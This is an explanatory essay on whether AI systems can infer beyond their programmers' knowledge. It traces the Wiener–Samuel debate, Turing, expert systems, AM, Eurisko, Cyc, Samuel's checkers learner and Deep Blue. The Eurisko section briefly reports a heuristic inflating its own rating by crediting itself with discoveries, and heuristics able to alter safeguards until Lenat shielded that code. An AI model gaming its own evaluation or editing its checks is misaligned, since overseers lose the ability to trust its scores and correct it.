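# Hand-written rules, learned representations, and what AI systems can infer beyond their programmers' knowledge

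## What would it mean for a program to infer more than its programmers know?

People have built artificial intelligence (AI) in two main ways. One is to write down what somebody knows about a task as rules or formulas that a computer can apply. The other, machine learning, is to write a procedure that adjusts a system until its outputs fit a collection of examples, or until it does well in practice. Hand-written rules dominated the field for much of its early history, but machine learning has since replaced them as the main approach. Most of what a system such as ChatGPT does depends on a vast set of numbers that no person chose.

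The question of whether a machine can infer things its programmers did not know predates working computers. Ada Lovelace touched on it in 1843, when she wrote about a mechanical computer that was never finished, and Alan Turing discussed it in 1950. In 1960 Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel debated it in the journal *Science*, using Samuel's checkers (draughts) program as their main example. Both accepted that the program could beat Samuel, but they disagreed about what that implied.

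### The exchange in *Science*

Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that machines "transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this could make them both effective and dangerous. He was answering what he took to be the ordinary person's view that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it, so a machine must always remain under its maker's control.

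Wiener had two arguments, and the simpler was about speed. A machine that works much faster and more precisely than people can outdo them at a task without being more intelligent, and they may understand how it did so only after it has finished. Wiener granted that people may be able to comprehend any machine's behaviour "sooner or later", but he thought this mattered little because criticism that comes too late prevents nothing. If a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum output, he wrote, unsold bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier.

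Wiener's other argument rests on learning. In the simplest kind of game-playing program, a person picks a few measurable factors, such as the pieces won or lost and their mobility, and gives each a fixed weight. The program then plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews past games, works out which weights would best have separated the wins from the losses, and uses those weights in later games. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, checkers programs were markedly better than the people who had programmed them. He admitted that the list of factors might be rigid, but said the programs showed originality in their tactics and "even in the detailed weighting of their strategy". His only evidence for this originality was the word of people who had played against the programs, which is thin. He also noted that the programs were clumsy in the endgame because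 most of them followed an identical strategy at every stage of play, so their designers' choices still affected how they played.

Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, replied that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the central passage of his reply. A machine is not a genie and has no will, Samuel wrote, and apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or subsidiary ones that follow from these by rules the programmer also specified. The machine can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed. Anyone who disagrees, he argued, must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

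Yet Samuel kept losing to his own program. His explanation, as the journalist Gilbert Burck reported it in *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964), was that the program used no information or technique that people could not know. It won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it complete in a few seconds a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. Samuel expected to see programs that modified their own rules, and even the way they modified them. This did not trouble him, since in each case a person would first have to show the machine how. In 1962 he had put the point as a paradox, that to make machines that appear smarter than man, "man himself must be smarter than the machine". He read this out to a later generation of researchers in *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going* (1983).

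Samuel did allow one apparent exception. People might some day build a machine as complex as the brain, and it might act independently of them. According to Burck, he thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night, because nobody understood the brain's connections well enough to copy them. His reasoning depends heavily on the premise that people have to understand an ability before they can give it to a machine.

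Samuel and Wiener disagreed about what it takes for a programmer to have "put in" a result, but they were fairly close on whether machines have wills. In comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) was still complaining of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". Yet in the same comments he endorsed Wiener's earlier view that the danger lay in "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not in an independent will. Wiener, in an interview for U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, attributed the danger to people's "intellectual laziness".

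### Lovelace's remark and Turing's answer

Samuel's position is an old one. The English mathematician Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, the general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" but could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace was describing the machines she had evidence about, and that her remark did not rule out a machine that learns. He also doubted that the standard was fair to machines, asking who can be certain that his own original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by teaching. That question applies to Samuel's argument too, because if having been taught disqualifies a machine from originality, it is hard to see how any educated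 person qualifies. Samuel would presumably have pointed to the human will. Two of his contemporaries, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, accepted the half of his dilemma that he thought absurd. Burck reported that they considered a person no more and no less determinate than a computer.

In his best-known reply, Turing wrote that machines took him by surprise "with great frequency", mostly because he had worked out what to expect in a hurry and got it wrong. He expected the objection that such surprises come from a creative act in the observer's own mind and reflect no credit on the machine. He thought this only led back to the argument about whether machines are conscious, and added that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act. He traced the belief that machines cannot surprise anyone to the mistaken assumption that a mind that has a fact immediately has all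 its consequences. Since minds don't work like that, the "mere working out of consequences" can have real value.

Surprise is a poor measure of originality, though, as Sylvie Delacroix, a professor of law and ethics, argues in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021). She contrasts Turing's surprise at his own slips with the surprise caused by a move that AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, played in 2016. The move was one of an immense number of legal ones, but no expert had seen its value, and it forced experts to rethink the game. Delacroix considers this a much weightier kind of surprise but still doesn't call it originality, which in her view requires a grasp of the shared expectations that one is challenging. Even under a less demanding definition, surprise is a poor measure because it depends as much on the observer, who may be careless, as on the machine.

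Turing's other reply, which does not depend on surprise, rests on his proposal to teach machines. He estimated that sixty programmers working at his own pace, about a thousand digits a day, might need fifty years to write a program that could pass for a person in conversation. He wanted a faster method, and suggested programming something like a child's mind, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and then teaching it. A punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward signal would make it more likely. He had tried this on a small scale, without much success by his own account. The teacher of such a machine, he argued, will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict how the pupil will behave. Turing thought that, given this, the idea that a machine can only do what we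 know how to order it to do "appears strange".

Turing also addressed an apparent paradox in this. A program's rules are supposed to determine how it will respond to anything that happens to it, so how can learning change them? He answered that the rules that change are more modest ones, valid only temporarily. He compared the arrangement to the United States Constitution, presumably thinking of ordinary laws as the part that changes. The programmers write the permanent rules, including the rule for learning, and the program acquires the temporary ones through experience. Samuel's slogan is plainly true of the permanent rules, but whether it is true of the temporary ones depends on whether writing the method counts as putting in everything the method produces.

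### Deduction and induction

The answer depends partly on the kind of inference. If a child knows that everybody in her village speaks English and that Mary lives there, she can deduce that Mary speaks English. Deduction draws out what the premises already contain, so its conclusion must be true if they are. If the child instead concludes that everybody in the world speaks English because everybody she has met does, she is using induction. Her conclusion goes beyond her evidence, and in this case it is wrong. The example is adapted from Turing, who said that most English children reach this conclusion and decide that it is silly to learn French.

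A deduction can surprise the person who supplied the premises, for the reason Turing gave, though in principle that person could have reached it with enough time and care. But with induction, careful thought about the known cases isn't enough. The child can't work out what people speak in Lyon just by thinking about the people the child has met. When an inductive conclusion is right, it is because the unseen cases happen to resemble the seen ones in the way the learner assumed.

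This is a problem for Samuel's slogan, which made an exception only for malfunction. Turing had distinguished errors of functioning, where something in the machine breaks, from errors of conclusion, where a working machine prints something false. He expected any machine that used induction to make errors of conclusion occasionally. In those cases, no programmer put the false generalisation in, and nothing broke. Samuel could still correctly reply that somebody supplied the method and the examples, which together fixed the output. But "put in" would then cover results that nobody intended, foresaw or believed.

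### What people can state and what they can only do

As Turing described it, a programmer starts by asking a person how they do something, then translates the answer into instructions. This method requires explicit knowledge, which is knowledge a person can state well enough to write into a program as a rule, a fact or a formula. A rule here is an instruction of the form "if this holds, conclude that", such as "if the light is red, stop". A rule-based system is a program that draws conclusions by applying rules people wrote.

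Much of what people know does not come in that form. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called it tacit knowledge, and said in the 1960s that we can know more than we can tell. His standard example was that a person can pick out a friend's face among thousands of strangers without being able to explain how in terms that would let anyone else do it. Computer vision researchers ran into the same problem. Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, whom Burck quoted, observed that when a person classifies what he sees, the basis is often "unknown even to himself; it is too complex to be specified explicitly". Burck added that the researcher must specify it all the same if a machine is to do the job, which was a fair description of programming in 1964.

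Someone who cannot state a full rule can often name some of the features that matter. A feature is a measurable property of the input that a system uses in its judgements, such as an edge in a picture or the number of pieces each player has left. Wiener's "factors" were features. A person might be confident that piece count and mobility both matter in checkers without knowing whether one matters twice as much as the other.

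### Networks, weights and training

Machine learning can go further and leave the choice of features to the system as well. Most current systems do this with a neural network, which is a large formula made of many small, similar units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a number of its own, adds up the results and passes on a value that depends on the total. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on computes

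h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where f is some simple function, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. If the inputs are 0.5 and 0.2, the multipliers are 2 and −3, and b is zero, the total is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the unit passes on 0.4. The units usually stand in layers. The first layer receives the raw input, for example the brightness of every point in a photograph, each later layer works on the outputs of the one before, and the last gives the answer.

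The multipliers w, together with b, are the network's adjustable numbers, called weights. Two networks with the same layout but different weights can do entirely different things. The idea goes back at least to Wiener and Samuel's day. Burck described the Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built at Cornell, as a machine that got better at recognising letters and numerals because its connections grew stronger after successful responses. Samuel had this line of research in mind when he made his exception for an artificial brain.

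Training changes a network's weights so that its outputs improve. This requires a measure of how wrong the outputs are, called the loss. For classification, the loss is often the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. If a network shown a photograph of a dog gives "dog" a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01. At 0.7 it is about 0.36, and at 0.1 it is about 2.3, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The programmers choose the layout, the loss and the examples, and they write the procedure that adjusts the weights, but they do not choose the weights' values.

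The units in the middle of the network in effect measure properties of the input, and those properties change as the weights change. No programmer specifies them. The features that a network forms in training, held in its internal activity, are its learned representation. A language model is a network trained to predict text, typically the next word or fragment of a word given everything before it. Nobody gives it a grammar or a list of facts, so whatever grammar or facts it has must come from that training.

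### Four senses of "beyond"

The claim that a program infers more than its programmers know could mean at least four things.

- Derived conclusion: a consequence of the programmers' rules that they had not drawn. A journey planner contains only timetables and rules about changing trains, but it may find a fast route through a village station that had never occurred to anybody at the railway.
- Learned weighting: people define the features, and the system finds how much each one matters. An estate agent lists floor area, age and distance from the station, and a program works out from past sales what each of them adds to or takes off the price of a house.
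- Learned concept: the system forms a feature that its programmers did not define. A photo app trained on pictures labelled "dog" or "no dog" might come to compute something that tracks floppy ears, although no label and no line of code mentions ears.
- New knowledge: the system arrives at something true that no person knew. A bakery's forecasting program might pick up that rye bread sells badly on the day after a home football match, when neither the baker nor anybody else had noticed.

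Samuel said he lost at checkers because the program followed his instructions further than he could himself, which is a case of derived conclusions. Wiener's claim of originality was about learned weighting. He said outright that the repertory of factors was fixed, so he was not claiming a learned concept, and nothing in Samuel's reply denies that the program arrived at weightings Samuel had not chosen. Each man could therefore be right about the sense of "beyond" he had in mind. Wiener's worry about speed is a separate matter, since it concerns whether people can understand or predict a machine in time to act, and a system can be hard to predict without going beyond anybody's knowledge. Turing knew exactly what was in the short program he wrote for the Manchester computer, which answered one sixteen-figure number with another, but he defied anyone else to work out from its replies what it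 would say next.

The first three degrees are ordered by how much people supplied: the complete rules, then only the features, then neither. New knowledge is instead judged against what anyone knows, and a system could in principle reach it by any of the other three routes. A derived conclusion would qualify if no human had ever drawn it. Most learned concepts don't meet that standard. For example, a network that forms a feature for dogs has learned something its programmers could not state but already know tacitly, since nearly everyone can tell a dog from a cat.

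The degrees also require different evidence. Researchers can check a derived conclusion by retracing the steps from the rules, and a learned weighting by reading the numbers. For a learned concept, they have to look inside the network and show that its internal activity tracks, for example, dogs' ears rather than the grass that dogs tend to stand on. New knowledge requires the most evidence. Researchers have to establish that the result is true using something other than the system's own output, and search well enough to be confident that nobody already knew it.

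## How far could hand-written systems go beyond their authors?

In the 1970s and 1980s, the most ambitious rule-based systems were expert systems, which did part of a specialist's job, such as diagnosing an infection or choosing components for a complicated machine. To build one, programmers interviewed specialists and turned their answers into rules. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, applied whichever rules fitted the case. The best known is probably MYCIN, a Stanford program for advising doctors on bacterial infections.

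### A conclusion that nobody wrote down

Suppose three doctors each contribute one rule to a system of this kind.

- A parasitologist: if the patient's blood contains the vivax malaria parasite, then parasites may be dormant in the liver.
- A specialist in tropical medicine: if malaria parasites may be dormant in the liver, then the patient needs the drug primaquine.
- A haematologist: if the patient needs primaquine, then first test for G6PD deficiency, an inherited condition in which the drug can destroy red blood cells.

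A nurse enters a single fact, that the patient's blood contains vivax parasites. This matches the "if" part of the parasitologist's rule, so the engine adds that parasites may be dormant in the liver. That fact matches the tropical medicine rule, so the engine adds that the patient needs primaquine. This triggers the haematologist's rule, and the program advises a test for G6PD deficiency.

None of the three rules connects vivax malaria with G6PD deficiency, and it's possible that none of the three doctors had ever made the connection. The advice is a derived conclusion. It is also easy to check, since the program can print the rules it used in order. (MYCIN mostly worked backwards, from a possible conclusion to the facts that would support it, but the logic is the same.)

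The next patient has ovale malaria, which can also lie dormant in the liver. No rule mentions ovale, so the chain never starts and the program gives no advice about the test. The parasitologist would have included ovale if asked.

Real systems did surprise specialists. DENDRAL, another Stanford program, worked out possible structures for molecules. Chemists had published, in refereed journals, what they believed were complete lists of the structural isomers of certain formulae (the different ways of connecting the same atoms). The Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that DENDRAL's systematic search often found isomers the lists had missed. These structures followed from rules chemists already accepted, but if nobody had drawn them before, they were also new knowledge of a modest kind.

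### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Edward Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's designers, saw that the hardest part of building an expert system was getting the knowledge out of the expert. He called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Interviews are slow, but the more serious problem was that much of an expert's knowledge is tacit. A heart specialist can usually say what a test result means, but she may find it much harder to say why she ordered that test first. If a programmer presses her for a rule, she may offer a tidy one that she does not follow.

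According to *Knowledge Acquisition*, on the website of the computer scientist Tom Gruber, the knowledge acquisition bottleneck was the main reason expert systems never became ubiquitous. Businesses mostly chose relational databases instead. These store facts in tables but cannot reason from them, and they are far easier to build and maintain.

In his doctoral work, published as a book in 1989, Gruber tried to remove the programmer from the process. His program watched an expert complete a task and then asked the expert to justify each decision. In one experiment, it interviewed a cardiac surgeon about a patient with signs of heart disease to learn which sequence of tests and treatments would minimise the risk. But the program needed a fair amount of built-in knowledge about diagnosis to ask sensible questions, and it still relied on the surgeon's ability to give reasons.

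### AM and Eurisko

Lenat had already tried the more radical idea of having a program discover things without an expert. His doctoral project at Stanford, AM (for Automated Mathematician, 1976), started with about a hundred concepts from elementary set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb. One was roughly that a concept with very few examples may be more interesting in a more general form. AM could not prove anything, but it defined new concepts, looked for examples of them and proposed conjectures. In this way it arrived at the natural numbers, the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

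AM represented each concept as a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of the concept. The program for "set of sets" checked that a thing was a set and that each of its members was a set. AM could generalise this by replacing "set" with "list" throughout, which gave a test for lists of lists. It would then treat the new program as defining a worthwhile concept and start looking for examples.

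Lenat had not defined prime numbers for AM, but it reached them by editing definitions he had written, using editing operations he had also written. Lenat himself came to think that AM's success depended largely on the choice of language. Common mathematical ideas happen to be very short in Lisp, so small random-looking edits to one of them often produce another. Seen this way, Lenat wrote, it appears "much more like a fluke that AM worked". He also thought that AM's discovery of arithmetic meant little, because he had given it the idea of a bag (a collection that can contain the same item more than once), which is already the natural way to represent what one adds up.

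This also explains why AM stopped. As it built concepts out of other concepts, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and edits to half a page of code rarely produce anything useful. AM also could not discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up, according to *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984). It was still applying rules of thumb for sets after it had moved on to numbers.

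It is hard to say how much of AM's success came from Lenat. He watched it run and named the concepts he recognised, so the label "prime numbers" was his. Lenat and Brown came to see that the code behind innocuous phrases in the heuristics, such as "not often" and "similar to", contained a good deal of mathematical judgement. Stephen Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, recalls asking Lenat about AM in the early 1980s: "What did you put in? What did you get out?" He came away unconvinced. Ken Haase (1987) noted in *Discovery Systems* that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared". Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, found AM's behaviour interesting and novel but called AM a methodological failure, because nobody ran the follow-up studies that would have shown which parts mattered.

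Lenat's next program, Eurisko, was supposed to discover heuristics too. At first, its edits to heuristics almost always produced nonsense. Each heuristic had an "if" part and a "then" part, and either could be more than a page of code. Over about six years, Lenat split the heuristics into dozens of small, specialised slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Edits then started to produce useful heuristics.

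Eurisko's most famous result came from a science-fiction war game called Traveller. In its 1981 tournament, players designed fleets of up to 100 ships under a long set of rules, with about 50 adjustable properties per ship. The game's designers had concluded from their own computer model that the best fleet was about 20 huge ships. Lenat gave Eurisko a starting fleet of that sort. The program altered the design, simulated battles between the variants, and tried to extract a general rule from each result. After 1,300 hours of computing, it had arrived at a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and full of small missiles. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed about 15 of Eurisko's ships and 5 of the enemy's, which left the enemy with 15 ships against 81. Eurisko won the tournament. The organisers changed the rules, and it won again in 1982 with a fast fleet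 that had no armour.

Most of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 82 people became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew and put 101 people on them. The first hit reduced the crew to 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat pointed out that this had little to do with real naval warfare, but it was a consequence of the rules that their authors had overlooked. The tournament partly did what follow-up studies of AM would have done, because it tested the fleet against people who had good reason to look for its weaknesses.

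Lenat reviewed the results about every 12 hours of computing time, removing heuristics he thought were invalid and rewarding those he "understood and liked". He split the credit for the win "about 60/40%" in his own favour, but said that all the innovative designs came from the program and that neither of them could have won alone. The journalist George Johnson wrote that the fleet followed principles Eurisko discovered itself, "with some help from its inventor", which gives Lenat less credit than he gave himself. Nobody tested what Eurisko would have done without him.

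Some of Lenat's supervision was clearly necessary. One heuristic quickly reached nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko produced a highly rated conjecture. Lenat was excited by the rating until he saw how the heuristic had achieved it. Heuristics could alter any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard, so Lenat eventually had to put part of the code out of their reach.

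Eurisko did less well in fields that people had already studied thoroughly. It found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, and Lenat thought this might be because so many great mathematicians had already explored them. He recommended fields that were new, easy to simulate and too large for anyone to search by hand. Even in those fields, Eurisko eventually stopped finding new heuristics. Lenat concluded that people don't get stuck like this because they can draw analogies from an enormous store of ordinary knowledge, and that a program would need a similar store.

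### Cyc

In 1984 Lenat left Stanford to build that store through Cyc, a project to write down common sense as statements in logic. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives examples: nobody eats while asleep, a person's nose is normally visible but the heart is not, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Encyclopaedia writers leave such things out because readers already know them.

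Lenat would have preferred a program that learned all this by reading, but he thought that reading already required common sense. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Lenat held that statistics about which words occur together could not settle such cases, but that anyone who knows a few things about police and demonstrations could settle them easily. He thought learning in general had the same problem, since it "occurs at the fringe of what one already knows". His solution was to have people write the first million or so axioms by hand. From the mid-1990s, the program would acquire the rest by reading and machine learning.

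By 1995, after about a hundred person-years of work, Cyc had roughly 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms. It had also inferred and stored millions more assertions, but their number is weak evidence by itself that Cyc went far beyond its authors, because many inferences can be trivial. For example, Cyc contained about a thousand occupations. Its authors told it that surgeons are doctors, that masons are builders and so on, and added one general statement that two professions are more or less separate unless one is a type of the other. Cyc could then derive any of a million rules like "surgeons are rarely masons", which saved its authors from writing them but wouldn't teach anyone much.

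Cyc's derived conclusions became more useful when it applied its common-sense rules to other people's data. A prototype checked personnel records and could flag an employee who had apparently joined the company before being born. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a case from finance in which Cyc flagged potential insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. Any investigator would accept that rule, but few would think to apply it to an old chart.

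Common sense was hard to write down because most common-sense statements have exceptions. People can't usually see each other's hearts, for example, but a surgeon can see a patient's. Cyc's developers first tried attaching a numerical certainty to each statement, but this became unmanageable with dozens of people making up numbers. They instead made the statements true only by default and sorted them into hundreds of contexts, such as weddings, camping trips and driving. They also wanted a richer language and faster answers, so they gave up on guaranteeing that Cyc would find every conclusion that followed from its axioms, and in practice it couldn't reach some of them.

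In 1995 Lenat wrote that Cyc was approaching the point where reading and machine learning could take over, and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years. In 2016 he was still describing the "doneness of Cyc", meaning that most of what remained to add was specialist knowledge. But the head of the company selling it told MIT Technology Review that his staff prepared it for each customer by interviewing experts and going through documents, which is how programmers had built expert systems in the 1970s.

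Yuxi Liu, in *Cyc* (2025), puts the eventual total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is about 15,000 rules per person-year over the project's whole life, compared with about 10,000 up to 1995. The comparison is rough, since the two totals may not count the same things and some of the labour went into software. Still, if Cyc had started to teach itself on any large scale, the lifetime figure should be many times higher. Wolfram says that Cyc's backers had expected a few thousand person-years of work, which is about what it got, so the project did not simply run out of money too early.

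It is harder to establish why the second stage never came, because outsiders could seldom test the system. Wolfram repeatedly asked to try Cyc, and Lenat promised him access several times, but Wolfram never got it. Eventually Lenat told him, "I'm worried you're going to think it's bogus." Wolfram had a good test in mind, but they never tried it. He wanted to ask how many marbles Mary has if she starts with seven and three fall down a drain. His own software could do the arithmetic but lacked the common sense about drains that Cyc was supposed to have.

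One plausible explanation is that 30 million rules still left too many gaps for reliable reading. Another is that Lenat was wrong about the order in which things had to happen. Language models started from text, with no hand-written axioms, and now easily handle sentences like the one about the police. Wolfram suspects that they could generate many of the statements that people typed into Cyc, and he takes their success as strong evidence that common sense does not fundamentally require structured logic. This seems right, but it doesn't show that Lenat made a bad decision in 1984, when nobody had enough computing power or digital text to train such a model.

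Cyc's defenders judge it by other standards. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who worked with Lenat on his last paper, calls it "neither a success nor a failure" and points out that very few AI companies have survived for 40 years. He also quotes Ken Forbus of Northwestern University, whose group used Cyc's representations for decades. Forbus considers Cyc the first demonstration that symbolic reasoning can scale to cover significant parts of common sense, and the most advanced knowledge base in the range of human thoughts it can express. In Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc early on, credits it with techniques for reasoning at scale and representing context that have since affected most people's lives.

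Lenat replied that machine learning would remain flawed without some hand-coded knowledge. Near the end of his life he argued for combining language models with a system like Cyc to make the result more trustworthy. Marcus agreed, citing a muddled answer that Google's chatbot Bard gave in 2023. Language models have improved so much since then that the example is now weak evidence. The argument about trust has held up better, because a chain of explicit rules is still much easier to check than a network's weights. But these are mostly arguments that Cyc was useful or instructive, and they don't show that it ever started to learn for itself, as Lenat had planned.

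### Samuel's checkers program

Cyc's developers wrote the statements themselves and mostly avoided attaching numbers to them. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel had written the features for his checkers program but left the program to set the numbers. His 1960 reply to Wiener played down the significance of this, but his technical account, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), explains both what the program learned and what he could not get it to learn.

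The program chose a move by looking ahead. It worked out its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those and so on, usually for at least three moves. It then gave each resulting position a score and worked backwards, on the assumption that it would always pick the highest score and its opponent the lowest. The score was a weighted sum, which Samuel called the scoring polynomial:

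score = c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + … + c₁₆t₁₆.

Each term t was the difference between the two sides' ratings on some property of the position, such as mobility. Its coefficient c set how much that property counted, and whether it counted for or against the position. The number of pieces each side had left was scored separately, with a weight that the program could not change.

The program learned by comparing two scores. It saved the score it gave a position directly, and at its next move it calculated a new score by looking ahead, which is more reliable because it takes account of what can actually happen. If the later score was higher, the first had probably been too low, and the terms that had counted in the program's favour deserved more weight; they deserved less if the later score was lower. For each term, the program kept a running correlation between the sign of the term's contribution and the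 direction of the error, and it used these correlations to set the coefficients. The term with the largest correlation got the maximum coefficient, and the others got less on a steep scale. For example, if one term's correlation was three times another's, its coefficient was 2³, or eight, times as large.

Samuel noticed an obvious flaw in this method. A program adjusted only to make its early judgements agree with its later ones could succeed by counting the squares on the board, since that number never changes. Samuel prevented this by fixing the weight on pieces, which also defined the program's goal. He wrote that with the sign of that weight reversed, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers.

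The program could also change which terms it used. Samuel supplied 38, and the program used 16 at a time and kept the other 22 in reserve. After each move, it put a mark against the active term with the lowest correlation. When a term had eight marks, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and replaced it with the term at the top. For practice, Samuel had the program play as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its polynomial as it played, while Beta kept the same one for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over its polynomial. If Alpha failed three times, the program set Alpha's largest coefficient to zero, in case Alpha had got stuck.

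In the first test, Alpha started with 16 arbitrarily chosen terms of equal weight and played the first seven games extremely poorly. Later, some fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end of 28 games it was approaching what people called a better-than-average player. At least 20 different terms had held the top position, and two had returned to it with their signs reversed. Samuel thought this was far too erratic. He made several changes, including replacing terms more slowly, and a second series of games was much more stable.

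Samuel concluded that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of play, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. He had not given the program the correct weights, or even the correct signs, so it did learn the weighting itself. Its standard of play was not very high, though. Its openings were weak, and after 28 games it still couldn't win with two kings against one in a double corner.

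Many of the terms in Samuel's list were vaguely related to things that expert players consider, but he admitted that some of the concepts experts appeared to use "have eluded the writer's attempts at definition", so he could not program them. This problem later became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Samuel also expected readers to object that the program should generate the terms for itself. He agreed that this would be better, but wrote that "no satisfactory scheme for doing this has yet been devised".

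The two problems are connected. Suppose two positions get the same values on all 38 terms, but an expert can see that one is much stronger. The scoring polynomial gives them the same score whatever the coefficients are, so no amount of practice at adjusting the coefficients will separate them. Looking ahead may reveal the difference, but only if it shows up within a few moves. To do better, the system needs a term that measures what the expert sees. If nobody can define that term, the system has to form it itself, as a learned concept.

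Samuel had a partial solution. He allowed new terms that combined two old ones, so a term could indicate, for example, that a side was ahead in mobility and behind in control of the centre. His 27 simple terms would have given 1,404 such combinations, and he used only a few. The combinations could capture interactions that a plain sum misses, but they still couldn't distinguish positions that had the same values for all the simple terms. Some useful terms had no basis in checkers lore, so expert opinion was clearly not the only place to look. But Samuel, not the program, had found these terms, more or less by accident.

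In the same paper he also described a "Neural-Net Approach", which would start with a randomly connected network and train it by reward and punishment. He expected it to lead to general-purpose learning machines, but thought practical ones were a long way off. His own method was much more efficient, but it had to be reprogrammed for every new task.

### Deep Blue

Hand-written evaluation reached its peak with Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997. Like Samuel's program, it looked ahead and scored the resulting positions with a sum of weighted features, but on a far larger scale. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, report that the machine examined an average of 126 million positions per second during its longer searches in the match. In three minutes it could follow every line of play about 12 moves deep, counting both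 sides' moves, and forcing sequences much further.

Deep Blue evaluated positions using about 8,000 features. To value rooks, for example, it checked each file (column) of the board in turn. It looked at whether an enemy pawn stood on the file, what was blocking the way, whether one of its own pawns was there, how many of its rooks were not stuck behind its own pawns, and how central the file was. This gives 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 combinations, each with its own entry in a table. If a pawn in front of the rook could capture an enemy pawn, and so might soon leave the file, the rook got about half the value of an open file. According to Campbell and colleagues, this detail was critical in the second game against Kasparov.

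Deep Blue's designers made or tuned the large majority of its features and weights by hand. After an earlier version lost to Kasparov in 1996, they spent most of the time before the rematch on the evaluation, which grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000. Many of the additions were responses to particular mistakes seen in games against Kasparov and their grandmaster consultant, Joel Benjamin, so Deep Blue improved through what people learned from its games. The designers used automatic tools in only two instances. One tool identified features whose weights seemed to make little difference, so that the designers could re-examine them. The other tuned the weights for pawn shelter and showed that the designers had set them systematically too low. There was some evidence that Deep Blue played better after they raised these weights, so in this small area, at least, a program had set the weights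 of the designers' own features better than they had.

Deep Blue therefore won mainly through derived conclusions. Its designers could not have beaten Kasparov themselves, but they wrote rules and values whose consequences the machine could follow much further than any person. People still disagree about whether the search or the hand-written knowledge mattered more. The computer scientist Rich Sutton counts the match as a win for massive search over human knowledge. Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer, replies that it was a win for both, since many of the 8,000 features came from deep knowledge of chess. He guesses that the method behind AlphaZero, a later program with no hand-made features, would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997, though he admits that he has no evidence for this.

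## How does a network learn a visual category from examples?

Computer vision researchers faced a harder version of Samuel's problem, which was that he could not define some concepts. Nobody can describe a cat in terms of pixels, the tiny points that make up a digital image. If the cat moves a few centimetres to the left, nearly every pixel near it changes. For a long time, researchers dealt with this by designing the features themselves and having the program learn only the weights.

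### Features designed by hand

A feature descriptor is a formula that turns part of an image into a list of numbers, which ideally stays much the same when the object moves or the light changes. Two of the most widely used were SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), which David Lowe introduced in 1999, and HOG (histograms of oriented gradients), which Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs published in 2005 for finding pedestrians in photographs. Both mostly record the directions of edges.

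To compute HOG, a program first measures how steeply the brightness changes at each pixel, and in which direction. It divides the image into cells of 8 by 8 pixels and, for each cell, adds up the changes in each of nine ranges of direction. It then rescales these totals using the contrast in neighbouring cells, so that a pedestrian in the shade gives roughly the same numbers as one in the sun. A window of 64 by 128 pixels, large enough for a standing person, becomes a list of 3,780 numbers.

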